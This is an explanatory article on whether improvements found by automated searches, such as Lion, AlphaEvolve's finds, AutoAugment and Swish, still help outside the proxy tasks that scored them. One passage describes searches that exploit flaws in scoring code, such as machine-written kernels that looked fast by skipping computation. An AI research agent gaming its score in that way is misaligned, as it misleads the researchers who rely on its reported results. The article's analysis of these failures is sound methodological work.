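# Generality of machine-discovered improvements in neural network training and algorithms

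## What is a machine-discovered improvement, and what would make it general?

A machine-discovered improvement is a change, found by an automated search, to the way people build, train or run neural networks, or to an algorithm they rely on. The search generates many candidate designs, scores each one and keeps the best, with little or no human choice in between. People still decide what the search may vary and what counts as better. Since the late 2010s, such searches have found replacements for parts of neural networks that researchers used to design by hand, and more recently language models have taken over much of the work of proposing candidates. How useful a replacement is depends largely on whether it still helps outside the setting in which the search scored it.

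A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function called an activation function. The most familiar one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without this nonlinearity, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each computes and how they connect. Most language models use a variant of the Transformer, which combines information from different positions in a text through an operation called attention.

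Training a neural network means adjusting its weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. The optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. The standard choice, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses both to set how much that weight changes.

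All of this runs on kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or a TPU, Google's AI chip. Two kernels can compute the same numbers at very different speeds because much of the time is spent moving data around the chip. The algorithm is more abstract than any of these. For example, multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers with the schoolbook method, but 49 with a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

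To score a training run, researchers hold back some data and measure the finished model's prediction error on it. This is the validation loss, and lower is better. For language models a convenient unit is bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here the $x_i$ are the tokens (word fragments) of the held-back text, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes losses comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into a speedup, which is the resources the existing method needs to reach a given quality divided by those the new method needs.

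### One search, step by step

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code project, is among the simplest working examples. It uses a research agent, a language model that proposes changes to code, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. The agent can edit any part of one file, which holds a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop. The search space, the set of designs a search can propose, is therefore whatever that file could contain. A second file, which the agent may not edit, prepares the data and computes the score.

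Each candidate is one edited version of the first file. The agent trains it for five minutes on a single GPU and measures the validation bits per byte. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit as the new starting point; otherwise, it undoes the edit and tries something else. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

The five-minute run is the proxy task, the small, quick task on which the search scores its candidates. The target task is the larger or different one where someone means to use the result. Whether an improvement carries over from the proxy to the target matters to someone planning a month of training, but not to someone who only wants the best model that five minutes of training can produce.

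*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) applied the same keep-or-discard rule to an image classifier for about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. The paper points out that the rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, which tries one variation on the current design and keeps it only if it scores better. Such a search cannot return to an earlier branch or combine two changes that fail separately but would work together. In this run, a single early change supplied about 80% of the accuracy gained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For a long stretch afterward, plausible variations almost never helped.

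### Evolutionary search and AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary search keeps a whole population of designs in play. Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), used it at Google to look for new optimizers, and the search that produced their optimizer Lion is a good one to follow in detail. The candidates were short programs that take in a weight, its gradient and a step size and return the change to make. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions and stores the result, and the number of lines has no limit. The population started out as 1,000 copies of AdamW. Then the search repeated one cycle:

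1. Draw two programs at random and take the better-scoring one as the parent.
2. Copy the parent and mutate the copy, by inserting a random line, deleting a line or changing one argument of a line.
3. Train a small model with the mutated program and record its accuracy or its loss on validation data.
4. Add the new program to the population and remove the oldest one.

The mutations are random, so all the progress has to come from selection over many cycles. Sampling programs at random doesn't work. Chen and colleagues scored more than two million random programs on a task that took little compute, and the best performed much worse than AdamW. With selection, one search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs in about 72 hours on 100 TPU chips. Only 20,000 to 30,000 of those needed training, because an automatic check matched the others to equivalent programs that already had a score.

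That last figure also shows how wasteful blind mutation is. Most random edits to a program break it or change nothing that matters. Google DeepMind's FunSearch instead used a language model to write the mutations, for single functions of ten or twenty lines. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) treats FunSearch as the foundational system of a field that now has more than 180 papers, but notes that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs reached the system's headline mathematical result.

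*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the successor system of the same name works. A user supplies a complete program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. The language model responds with a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluation, and stores the new program and its scores in the database, where it can be used in later prompts.

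Several details make this practical. A fast model generates most of the candidates, and a stronger, slower one occasionally contributes a better idea. The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design. The system tests candidates in stages of increasing difficulty and drops weak ones before the stages that need the most computation.

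A single mutation can now change much more than one line of code. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model receives the code of a small image classifier and, in one reply, enlarges the network, switches the optimizer from Adam to AdamW and explains why both changes should help. Random edits would need many lucky steps to make the same changes. But selection still matters. When the team turned evolution off and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried.

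The wider search space also seems to matter a lot. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of searching for the smallest language model that gets below 1.05 bits per byte within ten minutes of training. With up to 100 experiments, a conventional method that tunes a fixed list of settings cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million. Six searches driven by the language model Claude Opus 5 ended between 13.2 and 17.8 million. Under this objective, agents found changes such as running one stored block of the network eight times in place of eight separate blocks, which is hard to reach by tuning the settings of an existing design. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search space, since the methods also differ in how they choose what to try.

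### Why the search happens on small tasks

Nobody can afford to score each candidate with a full-scale training run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, says that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Scoring 20,000 candidates that way, the low end of the number trained in the Lion search, would cost $55 billion and take one such cluster about 3,000 years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At that price, scoring a hundred candidates, the number *autoresearch* tests in one night, would cost $49 billion.

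The search runs on proxy tasks that need thousands of times less compute than the target. In the Lion project, each proxy took at most 20 minutes on one chip, and the target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger. In *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing mixtures of training data, training a 30-million-parameter proxy takes 0.2 GPU-hours, while one run of a 4-billion-parameter target takes about 1,700. Searches can also run in stages. In *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), candidates first compete on small subsets of the training data, and only those that pass get full training.

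Human researchers also test ideas at small scale and hope that they hold up at large scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a similar share for Olmo 3, whose final training took about 1.5 million of some 13.2 million GPU-hours. An automated search tests far more candidates at small scale before anyone runs a large test.

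Some discoveries avoid the problem because evaluating the target itself takes little compute. A kernel runs in a fraction of a second, so the search can time it on the chip it is meant for.

### Axes of generality

An improvement transfers when it still helps on a task other than the one on which the search found it. The new task can differ in several respects, and it makes sense to treat them as separate axes:

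- Model size. The proxy may have tens of millions of parameters and the target hundreds of billions.
- Training horizon, the length of training (in time, steps or data) for which the search scored the design.
- Data and modality. The new data may be other text, or images or sound.
- Codebase. The change moves into a program with different defaults, some of which may already do the same job.
- Hardware. A faster GPU gets through more data in five minutes, so the best five-minute design can differ from one machine to the next. Karpathy warns that *autoresearch* results do not compare across platforms for this reason.
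- Objective. The search may have minimised training data, say, while the user cares about training time or the speed of the finished model.

An improvement can pass on one axis and fail on another. One of the *Auto-Research Arena* searches looked for a program that reached the quality threshold on as few tokens of training text as possible, with ten minutes of training per candidate. The team later retrained a program from that search for an hour, alongside the reference program from which the search had started. The discovered program reached 0.9593 bits per byte at 30 minutes, and the reference took about 47.6 minutes to reach the same level. The program had been selected for saving data but also saved time, with a speedup of about 1.6, so it passed on the objective axis. It failed on the training horizon. It had lost its lead by about minute 51, and at 60 minutes the reference was ahead,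 0.9295 to 0.9478. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learning rate, the setting that scales each step of training, which the program had cut to a floor of 2% by about minute 27. Cutting it that early suits a short run but leaves little room to improve in a long one.

When Safdar and Saadeldin's agent moved from a model with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10 to one with 22 million on the harder CIFAR-100, several training settings that had helped began to hurt, and some that had hurt began to help. It is unclear from this run what caused the reversals, because model size and dataset changed together and, as the researchers acknowledge, parts of the evaluation protocol differed too. They recommend recording the scale, dataset and training length under which each improvement worked, and retesting the most important improvements whenever those conditions change.

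### Three kinds of find

How much of this testing a find needs depends on what it is. Some are algorithms with a proof. The rule for multiplying two matrices of a given size corresponds to a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers $T$, and a method that uses $R$ multiplications corresponds to a way of writing that array as a sum of $R$ simple pieces:

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

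Anyone can multiply out the right-hand side and compare it with $T$ entry by entry. AlphaEvolve found such a sum with $R = 48$ for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, and rounding to whole and half numbers made the check exact. The method is therefore correct for every pair of such matrices on any machine, with no need for further trials. Its speed relative to existing kernels still has to be measured.

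No theorem guarantees that a better activation function, optimizer or architecture will stay better in a new setting, for example that Lion will beat AdamW in a network of a hundred billion parameters. The evidence comes from comparisons, each limited to the model sizes, datasets and run lengths that were tested. Confidence that an improvement is general therefore has to be built up along one of these dimensions at a time.

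Some discovered improvements are settings or programs fitted to one machine or workload. AlphaEvolve produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, a few lines of code based on how much of a machine's free processor time and memory a job would take. The search scored candidates in a simulator built on historical records. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best candidate on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and after deployment they measured an average saving of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. New samples from the same workload are the right test for this kind of improvement, but they give another company little reason to expect the same saving. Novikov and colleagues present the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity.

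Many discoveries fit more than one of these categories. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for choosing the size of the tiles, or blocks, into which a kernel divides a large matrix multiplication. The rule changes only how the work is divided, so it doesn't affect whether the result is correct, but its effect on speed has to be measured. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The token-saving program from *Auto-Research Arena* is mixed too. It combines a learning-rate schedule fitted to a ten-minute run with other changes that might help at any length. Retraining with the whole program for an hour can't separate the schedule's effect from that of the other changes.

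## Why can the winner of a search fail outside it?

A design can win on the proxy task and do worse than expected on the target task for at least four reasons. Its score may have been partly luck (selection bias). Designs may rank differently on the two tasks. The design may exploit a flaw in the scoring. The existing method it beat may have been badly tuned. These causes produce different evidence and need different fixes.

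| Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | The gain shrinks when someone reruns the same design on the same proxy | Repeated runs with new random seeds and fresh validation data |
| Misleading proxy | The gain survives reruns on the proxy but shrinks or reverses on the target | A proxy closer to the target, or a search on the target itself |
| Scoring flaw | The gain disappears once someone repairs the scoring | Scoring code, test data and time limits that the search cannot reach |
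| Weak baseline | The gain disappears once someone tunes the existing method, and unrelated changes beat that method too | A tuned baseline, with as much care and compute as its challenger gets |

### Selection bias

Every score contains some luck, because a training run starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order, and the validation set is only a sample. Even if each score is fair by itself, the highest of many probably belongs to a design that was lucky as well as good. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimates the value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth eight dollars, in which the winning bid averaged just over ten dollars.

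A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the candidates' true gains over the baseline follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with spread, or standard deviation, $t$. Each measurement adds independent noise, also normal and centred on zero, with spread $s$. A candidate with true gain $g$ and noise $e$ then has the measured gain $m = g + e$. Given $m$, the probability of each possible $g$ is proportional to

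$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2t^2}-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

As a function of $g$ this is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where $g/t^2 = (m-g)/s^2$. Solving for $g$ gives the expected true gain:

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid m] = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,m$$

The formula also applies to the winner, because the search picks it from measured gains alone and the other candidates' scores carry no information about its true gain. The noise $s$ includes only luck that differs between designs. An unusually easy validation set raises every score, including the baseline's, so its effect on the measured gain largely cancels out.

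With 700 candidates, $t = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$ percentage points of accuracy, the measured gains have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.22$ points. The largest of 700 normal draws lies on average about 3.14 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured gain is about 0.70 points. The fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ is one fifth, so its true gain is only about 0.14 points. The best of the 700 designs has a true gain of about 0.31 points, but noise usually prevents the search from identifying it.

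The formula assumes that the average candidate neither helps nor hurts. If the average is negative, the winner's expected gain shrinks toward that negative number. If every true gain in the example were 0.2 points lower, a winner that measured 0.50 would have an expected true gain of about −0.06. A negative average can easily occur in practice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. Only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first one helped, depending on the model and task.

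Hu and Tang also tested the shrinkage formula directly. From each batch of four rewrites, they picked the one that scored best on a small set of questions, then measured its lead over the batch average on other questions. When they selected on 16 questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead. The formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, but overestimated it where true gains had heavy tails, as when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

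How much to discount a winner's score depends on how far it leads the other candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that selection bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and candidates are nearly tied. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), the bias builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead. A design that halves training time across repeated runs therefore needs little correction, but a gain of a tenth of a point by the best of hundreds of candidates may be mostly luck.

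### From the proxy to the target

The 0.14 points in the example are a true gain, but only on the proxy. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between designs' true gains on the proxy and on the target, and $t_{\text{target}}$ the spread of true gains on the target. If both sets of gains are jointly normal and centred on zero, the winner's expected gain on the target is

$$\rho \cdot \frac{t_{\text{target}}}{t} \cdot \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\, m$$

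With equal spreads, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the 0.14 to 0.11, and one of 0.5 reduces it to 0.07, a tenth of what the search reported. A correlation of zero leaves no gain, and a negative one makes the winner harmful. More reruns on the proxy would confirm the 0.14 more precisely but would not reveal the problem.

### AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment

The best-documented early case comes from data augmentation, which distorts training images, for example by rotating, shearing or recolouring them, so that a network learns from more variety than the dataset contains. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues at Google automated the choice of distortions in *AutoAugment* (2018). Each candidate policy held five pairs of distortions, and each distortion had its own probability and strength, which gave about $10^{32}$ possible policies. A controller network proposed about 15,000 policies per dataset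 and learned from their scores.

The proxy task for each policy was to train a small image classifier for 120 epochs, or passes through the data, on 4,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the search used 6,000 images from 120 classes. Even so, the searches took about 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

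The policies did transfer. On the full CIFAR-10, the error of a larger network fell from 3.1% to 2.6%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, rose from 76.3% to 77.6%. The policy found on ImageNet also reduced errors on all five other datasets that Cubuk and colleagues tried. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the error fell from 19.4% to 13.1%. But an improvement over the old default doesn't show that the search had found the right policy for the larger task.

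Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues tested that assumption a year later in *RandAugment* (2019). They replaced the elaborate policy with a single adjustable strength. For every training image, the program drew one of 14 distortions at random and applied it at that strength, on a scale from 0 to 30. They looked for the best strength on CIFAR-10, first for seven widths of the same network and then for eight training-set sizes. They averaged each result over 20 random initialisations, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the results.

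The best distortion strength rose steadily with the width of the network and also rose with the number of training images. A search on a small network and a few thousand images therefore tends to choose distortions that are too weak for the full task, and AutoAugment's policy keeps the same average strength whatever the size of the network or dataset. The increase with data surprised the researchers, since smaller datasets usually need more protection against memorisation. They suggested that heavy distortion may obscure the signal when there are few images.

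Their remedy was to drop the proxy. RandAugment has two settings, the strength and the number of distortions per image, which a user chooses by trying a few combinations on the target task itself. The best strength found on ImageNet was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for the larger EfficientNet-B5. RandAugment tied with AutoAugment at 77.6% on ResNet-50 and beat it by 85.0% to 84.4% on the still larger EfficientNet-B7. The 2020 conference version of *RandAugment* revises the EfficientNet-B7 result to 84.7% against 84.3% and reduces the lead on B5 from 0.6 points to 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other. The proxy led the search to the wrong strength, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

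The direction of the trend doesn't hold everywhere. In RandAugment's own tests on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best strength was 9 for two networks trained on the 73,000 core images. It fell to 5 and 7 when another 531,000 easier images were added, though other settings changed as well. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?*, found a clear trend in the opposite direction for networks that learn from unlabelled images, with weaker distortion working better on larger datasets. Their strongest augmentation crops an image to a small piece, and the best minimum size for that piece was 2% of the image with half of CIFAR-10, 8% with all of it and 30% with a million generated images added. In both kinds of training, the best setting for a small dataset was not the best for a large one.

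*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the search. It picks one distortion at random for each image and applies it at a random strength. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this reached 78.07% accuracy, against the 77.6% published for both AutoAugment and RandAugment. Müller and Hutter also ran a full search over 90 RandAugment settings on CIFAR-10, which reached 96.42% after 91 training runs, including the final one. TrivialAugment reached 96.62% with a single training run, though a version with a wider range of strengths reached 96.32%.

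Cubuk and colleagues compared AutoAugment's learned policy with random policies, which did worse, averaging 3.1% error against 2.6%. But each random policy stayed fixed for a whole training run, whereas TrivialAugment draws a new distortion at random for every image. The variety of distortions that people had put into the search space seems to have mattered more than the particular policy AutoAugment selected from it after 15,000 trials.

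Later work mostly supports this reading for image classification. *FreeAugment* (2024), which proposes a new search method, says that AutoAugment and two of its successors do no better than random methods such as TrivialAugment. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) found that random draws from all 14 available distortions beat no augmentation on most tasks, and random draws from a well-chosen subset beat the best single distortion on every task. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) still describes search-based methods as performing better. Its own method, which uses no search but adapts the distortion to each image, reached 78.31% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, slightly above TrivialAugment's published figure. Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection, where the network must also locate objects in the image.

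The newest test measures how well the proxy ranks programs. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, scored thousands of augmentation programs after one epoch of training, then retrained the top scorers for 20 epochs. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.756 on SVHN and 0.470 on CIFAR-10 with the MobileNetV2 network. With a ResNet, it was close to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each correlation comes from 41 to 43 retrained programs with one seed, so the ResNet results rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

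A low correlation between measured scores can come from noise as well as from real disagreement. Noise is probably not the main cause here, because one-epoch scores from two separately trained networks correlated at 0.816 over the same range of scores. But the retrained programs cluster near the top of that range, where noise has more influence. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, training without augmentation beat TrivialAugment, 58.3% to 46.7%. After 20 epochs TrivialAugment led, 80.4% to 76.6%, and the order flipped in the same way on the other two datasets. Strong distortion slows early learning but improves accuracy later, so a one-epoch proxy underrates it. Changing the network reduced agreement much less, with results after 20 epochs correlating at 0.855 between the ResNet and MobileNetV2.

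### Flawed scoring and weak baselines

A search maximises whatever the scoring code measures, including things its designers didn't mean to reward. Some machine-found activation functions have scored higher by using statistics of the whole batch of examples, and some machine-written kernels have looked fast because they skipped part of the computation. Such gains can be large and repeatable, so running more seeds makes them look more convincing without revealing the problem.

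Zhang and Zhao (*Winning by Peeking*, 2026) found a failure of this kind in their own software. ORCETRA searches for prediction models for tables of data, and it appeared to beat two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But its search scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while the other tools used the test data only once. ORCETRA also checked its 60-second limit only before starting a candidate, so a slow one could run past it. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

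Zhang and Zhao then selected candidates on separate validation data, enforced the deadline from outside the tools and gave each tool an equal share of the machine. On the datasets they reran, ORCETRA's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 points of the drop to selecting on the test data and most of the rest to unequal computing time, since the established tools had received about half the time. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. Selecting on the test data inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicts, because all candidates were scored on the same test rows and their chance errors were correlated. The original lead was overwhelmingly significant by the usual statistical test, but that test could not detect an unfair comparison.

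Weak baselines also arise when researchers copy a number from an older paper. For CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues tuned the learning rate of most of their networks for the standard augmentation and then reused it for AutoAugment, which if anything favours the baseline. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, they took the baseline's 76.3% accuracy from earlier work. When Müller and Hutter retrained that baseline with their own code, it reached 77.20%. AutoAugment's 77.6% is 1.3 points above the copied figure but only 0.4 points above the retrained one. Some of the difference between the two baseline figures may come from details of the training programs, which is a reason to run the baseline and AutoAugment in the same program.

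### Why more search can make transfer worse

In the simple model, a longer search never lowers the winner's expected true value, but it becomes very inefficient. With 7,000 candidates instead of 700, the winner's measured value would rise from 0.70 to 0.84 points, while its true value would rise from 0.14 to 0.17. Ten times the computation would add only 0.03 points of true value and increase the overstatement from 0.56 to 0.67.

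But real candidates aren't all equally noisy. Suppose one design in a hundred trains erratically, with a noise spread of 1 point instead of 0.2. The winner of 70 candidates is then worth about 0.09 points on average, and the winner of 700 only about 0.04. In the larger search, an erratic design usually has a run lucky enough to beat all the stable ones.

A misleading proxy can produce the same decline without any noise. Some changes help almost everywhere, while others help only on the proxy, such as learning-rate schedules fitted to short runs. Once a search has used up the general improvements it can find, it can still raise its score with specialised ones, which may hurt performance on the target. This is meta-overfitting, which Chen and colleagues measured during the search for Lion. *Decision System Engineering* notes the same pattern when a program uses an imperfect score to pick the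 best of many outputs. As the number of outputs grows, the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

The augmentation results of Shrestha and colleagues look like an example of this. Their largest search tried 6,000 random combinations of distortions per dataset and ranked first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after one epoch of training. After 20 epochs, it had dropped to fifth of nine methods on CIFAR-10 and third on CIFAR-100, where the winner was chosen from only ten programs written by a language model. The comparison can't establish whether the extra selection caused the drop, because the language model may simply have proposed better programs. Retraining a random sample of the 6,000 combinations would separate the two explanations, but the team didn't do this.

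A search loop that builds on each winner can also make a design steadily worse while every accepted change measures as a gain. Hu and Tang show that this happens when proposals are slightly harmful on average and the differences between them are too small to measure, because a keep-if-better rule then accepts harmful changes by luck. Testing more proposals per round speeds up the decline. This result assumes fresh test questions each round. Such a decline appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in their larger preregistered study, so it is possible but not the usual outcome.

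### What the usual checks repair

Testing each candidate with several seeds reduces the noise in its score and can be a better use of computation than testing more candidates. Suppose the search in the example used its 700 runs to test 175 designs four times each instead of 700 designs once. Averaging four runs halves the noise to 0.1 points. The winner would then have a smaller measured gain, 0.38 points, but a larger true gain, 0.19 points instead of 0.14.

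New seeds don't remove luck that comes from the validation data, because every rerun uses the same examples. In the registered study by Hu and Tang, loops that reused 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on new questions, compared with 1 to 5 points for loops that reused 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Statistical corrections need no extra runs, but *Valuing Winners* reports that some overshoot and make a winner look worse than it is. An unbiased estimate also doesn't produce a better design. Stricter rules for accepting changes, including one that confirmed each winner on separate questions, did no better over whole runs than keeping the version with the best score.

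Testing on held-out tasks, which the search never uses for scoring, can reveal that a design suits only the proxy. These tests work to the extent that the tasks resemble the target in the ways that matter. Five-minute runs on twenty new datasets would not reveal a failure that appears only after an hour. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model predicts past outcomes almost perfectly, even on held-out data. The option the model rates highest lies in the rare region where it is wrong, so none of the predicted benefit is real. Held-out tasks also lose their value if researchers repeatedly use them to choose designs, because the tasks then become part of the search.

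Testing designs in stages of increasing scale can show whether their ranking changes with model size or training length, the factors most likely to change it, but only up to the largest stage. It also can't recover a good design eliminated at an early stage. A one-epoch first stage would have discarded TrivialAugment in favour of no augmentation on all three datasets. Shrestha and colleagues found that accuracy halfway through a 20-epoch run correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the final result on the ResNet. That makes ten epochs a promising first stage, but the figure is optimistic because both measurements come from the same run. For a setting such as distortion strength, researchers can also use the stages to find the best value at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, instead of reusing one value at larger sizes.

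None of these checks fixes a scoring flaw or weak baseline carried over from one test to the next. ORCETRA's lead was measured across 513 datasets, but on all of them it chose its result by test score and had no firm time limit. A larger test of a new design therefore needs a new check of the scoring and a baseline retuned at that size.

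## Did Swish and later machine-found activation functions hold up?

Activation functions are a good place to start checking transfer because swapping them takes a single line of code and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The best-known machine-found one is Swish, which came from a 2017 search at Google. Many current language models contain it, though mostly inside a larger unit that people designed. People had also proposed the function before the search found it. A 2026 search with AlphaEvolve produced one modest improvement and several functions that failed badly outside the search.

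### The 2017 search

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built their candidates from "core units". A core unit passes each of its two inputs through a function of one variable, then combines the results with a function of two variables. The 25 one-variable functions included $x$, $x^2$, $\sin x$, $\max(x,0)$ and the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The ten two-variable functions included sums, products, maxima and $\sigma(x_1)\cdot x_2$. Some of these functions contained a number $\beta$ that the network learned along with its weights.

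A single core unit with these lists allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 formulas, few enough to try them all. Chains of several units allow around $10^{12}$, so for those a controller network proposed candidates and learned from their scores, much as in AutoAugment.

The proxy task was to train ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with the candidate function in place of ReLU. Complicated formulas consistently scored worse than simple ones, and the best used only one or two core units. Ramachandran and colleagues suspected that complicated functions make the network harder to train.

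They then put the eight best new functions into three larger networks and trained each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, taking the median of five runs. Six of the eight lost to ReLU in at least one of these comparisons, and two collapsed. With a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, for instance, $x\cdot(\sinh^{-1}x)^2$ reached 52.8% accuracy against ReLU's 74.2%. So most of the winners on the small network did not survive even a move to larger networks on much the same kind of image. The two that matched or beat ReLU every time were $\max(x,\sigma(x))$ and the function that the team chose to pursue and named Swish:

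$$\text{Swish}_\beta(x) = x\cdot\sigma(\beta x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

At $\beta = 0$, Swish is the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU. With $\beta = 1$, it is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs, but it dips to about −0.28 near $x = -1.28$.

### ImageNet, translation and other language tasks

The abstract of the 2017 paper reports that Swish beat ReLU on ImageNet by 0.9 percentage points in Mobile NASNet-A, a network small enough for phones, and by 0.6 in the much larger Inception-ResNet-v2. These figures match the best of three runs with $\beta$ fixed at 1. With a learned $\beta$, the best runs were 1.4 and 0.5 points ahead. The table shows accuracy on all five ImageNet networks, with medians for the two that the team trained three times. Its last column shows the best of the six human-designed alternatives to ReLU in the same experiments.

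| Network | ReLU | Swish, β = 1 | Swish, learned β | Best human-designed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 74.7 (PReLU) |
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 (PReLU) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 (Softplus) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 (Softplus) |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.6 (Softplus) |

The comparison with ReLU looks fair. Each function was tested with at least three learning rates, and the other settings came from networks designed around ReLU. The gains are largest on the two small networks designed for phones and nearly vanish on Inception-v4, though these networks differ in much more than size.

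ReLU was also not the strongest competitor to Swish. On every network, at least one older alternative came within 0.2 points of Swish or beat it. These alternatives included PReLU, which is ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs, and Softplus, the smooth curve $\ln(1+e^x)$. Picking the best of six after seeing the results favors the alternatives, though, and none of them did well everywhere, whereas Swish was consistent. Softplus was the strongest alternative on all three Inception networks but did very badly at translation.

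On English-to-German translation, the team used a 12-layer Transformer and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations. Swish with $\beta = 1$ beat ReLU on all four test sets, by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 points. With a learned $\beta$, it scored higher than ReLU on two sets and lower on the other two. The differences are small, and the team reported no repeated runs.

The 2017 search as a whole did less well in an independent test. *Is it Time to Swish?* (Eger, Youssef and Gurevych, 2019) compared 21 activation functions on eight language tasks. Six of them came from the search, the same six that Ramachandran and colleagues had judged to work on larger networks, and most of these did poorly. Swish did well on several tasks, but less reliably than penalized tanh, an obscure function designed by people. On sentence classification with well-chosen settings, ReLU came first,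 but the worst of the 21 was only about two points behind, so the choice among many of these functions matters little there.

### People had found it first

In February 2017, eight months before the search paper, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed $x\cdot\sigma(x)$ in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* and called it SiLU. They derived it from their earlier theoretical work, which used the energy of a probabilistic network to estimate how good a game position was. In that formula, each hidden unit contributes exactly $z\cdot\sigma(z)$. Their evidence that the function helped was weak. In a simplified Tetris, shallow networks averaged 214 points with SiLU and 191 with ReLU, but deep networks averaged 217 with SiLU and 215 with ReLU, which was not a significant difference.

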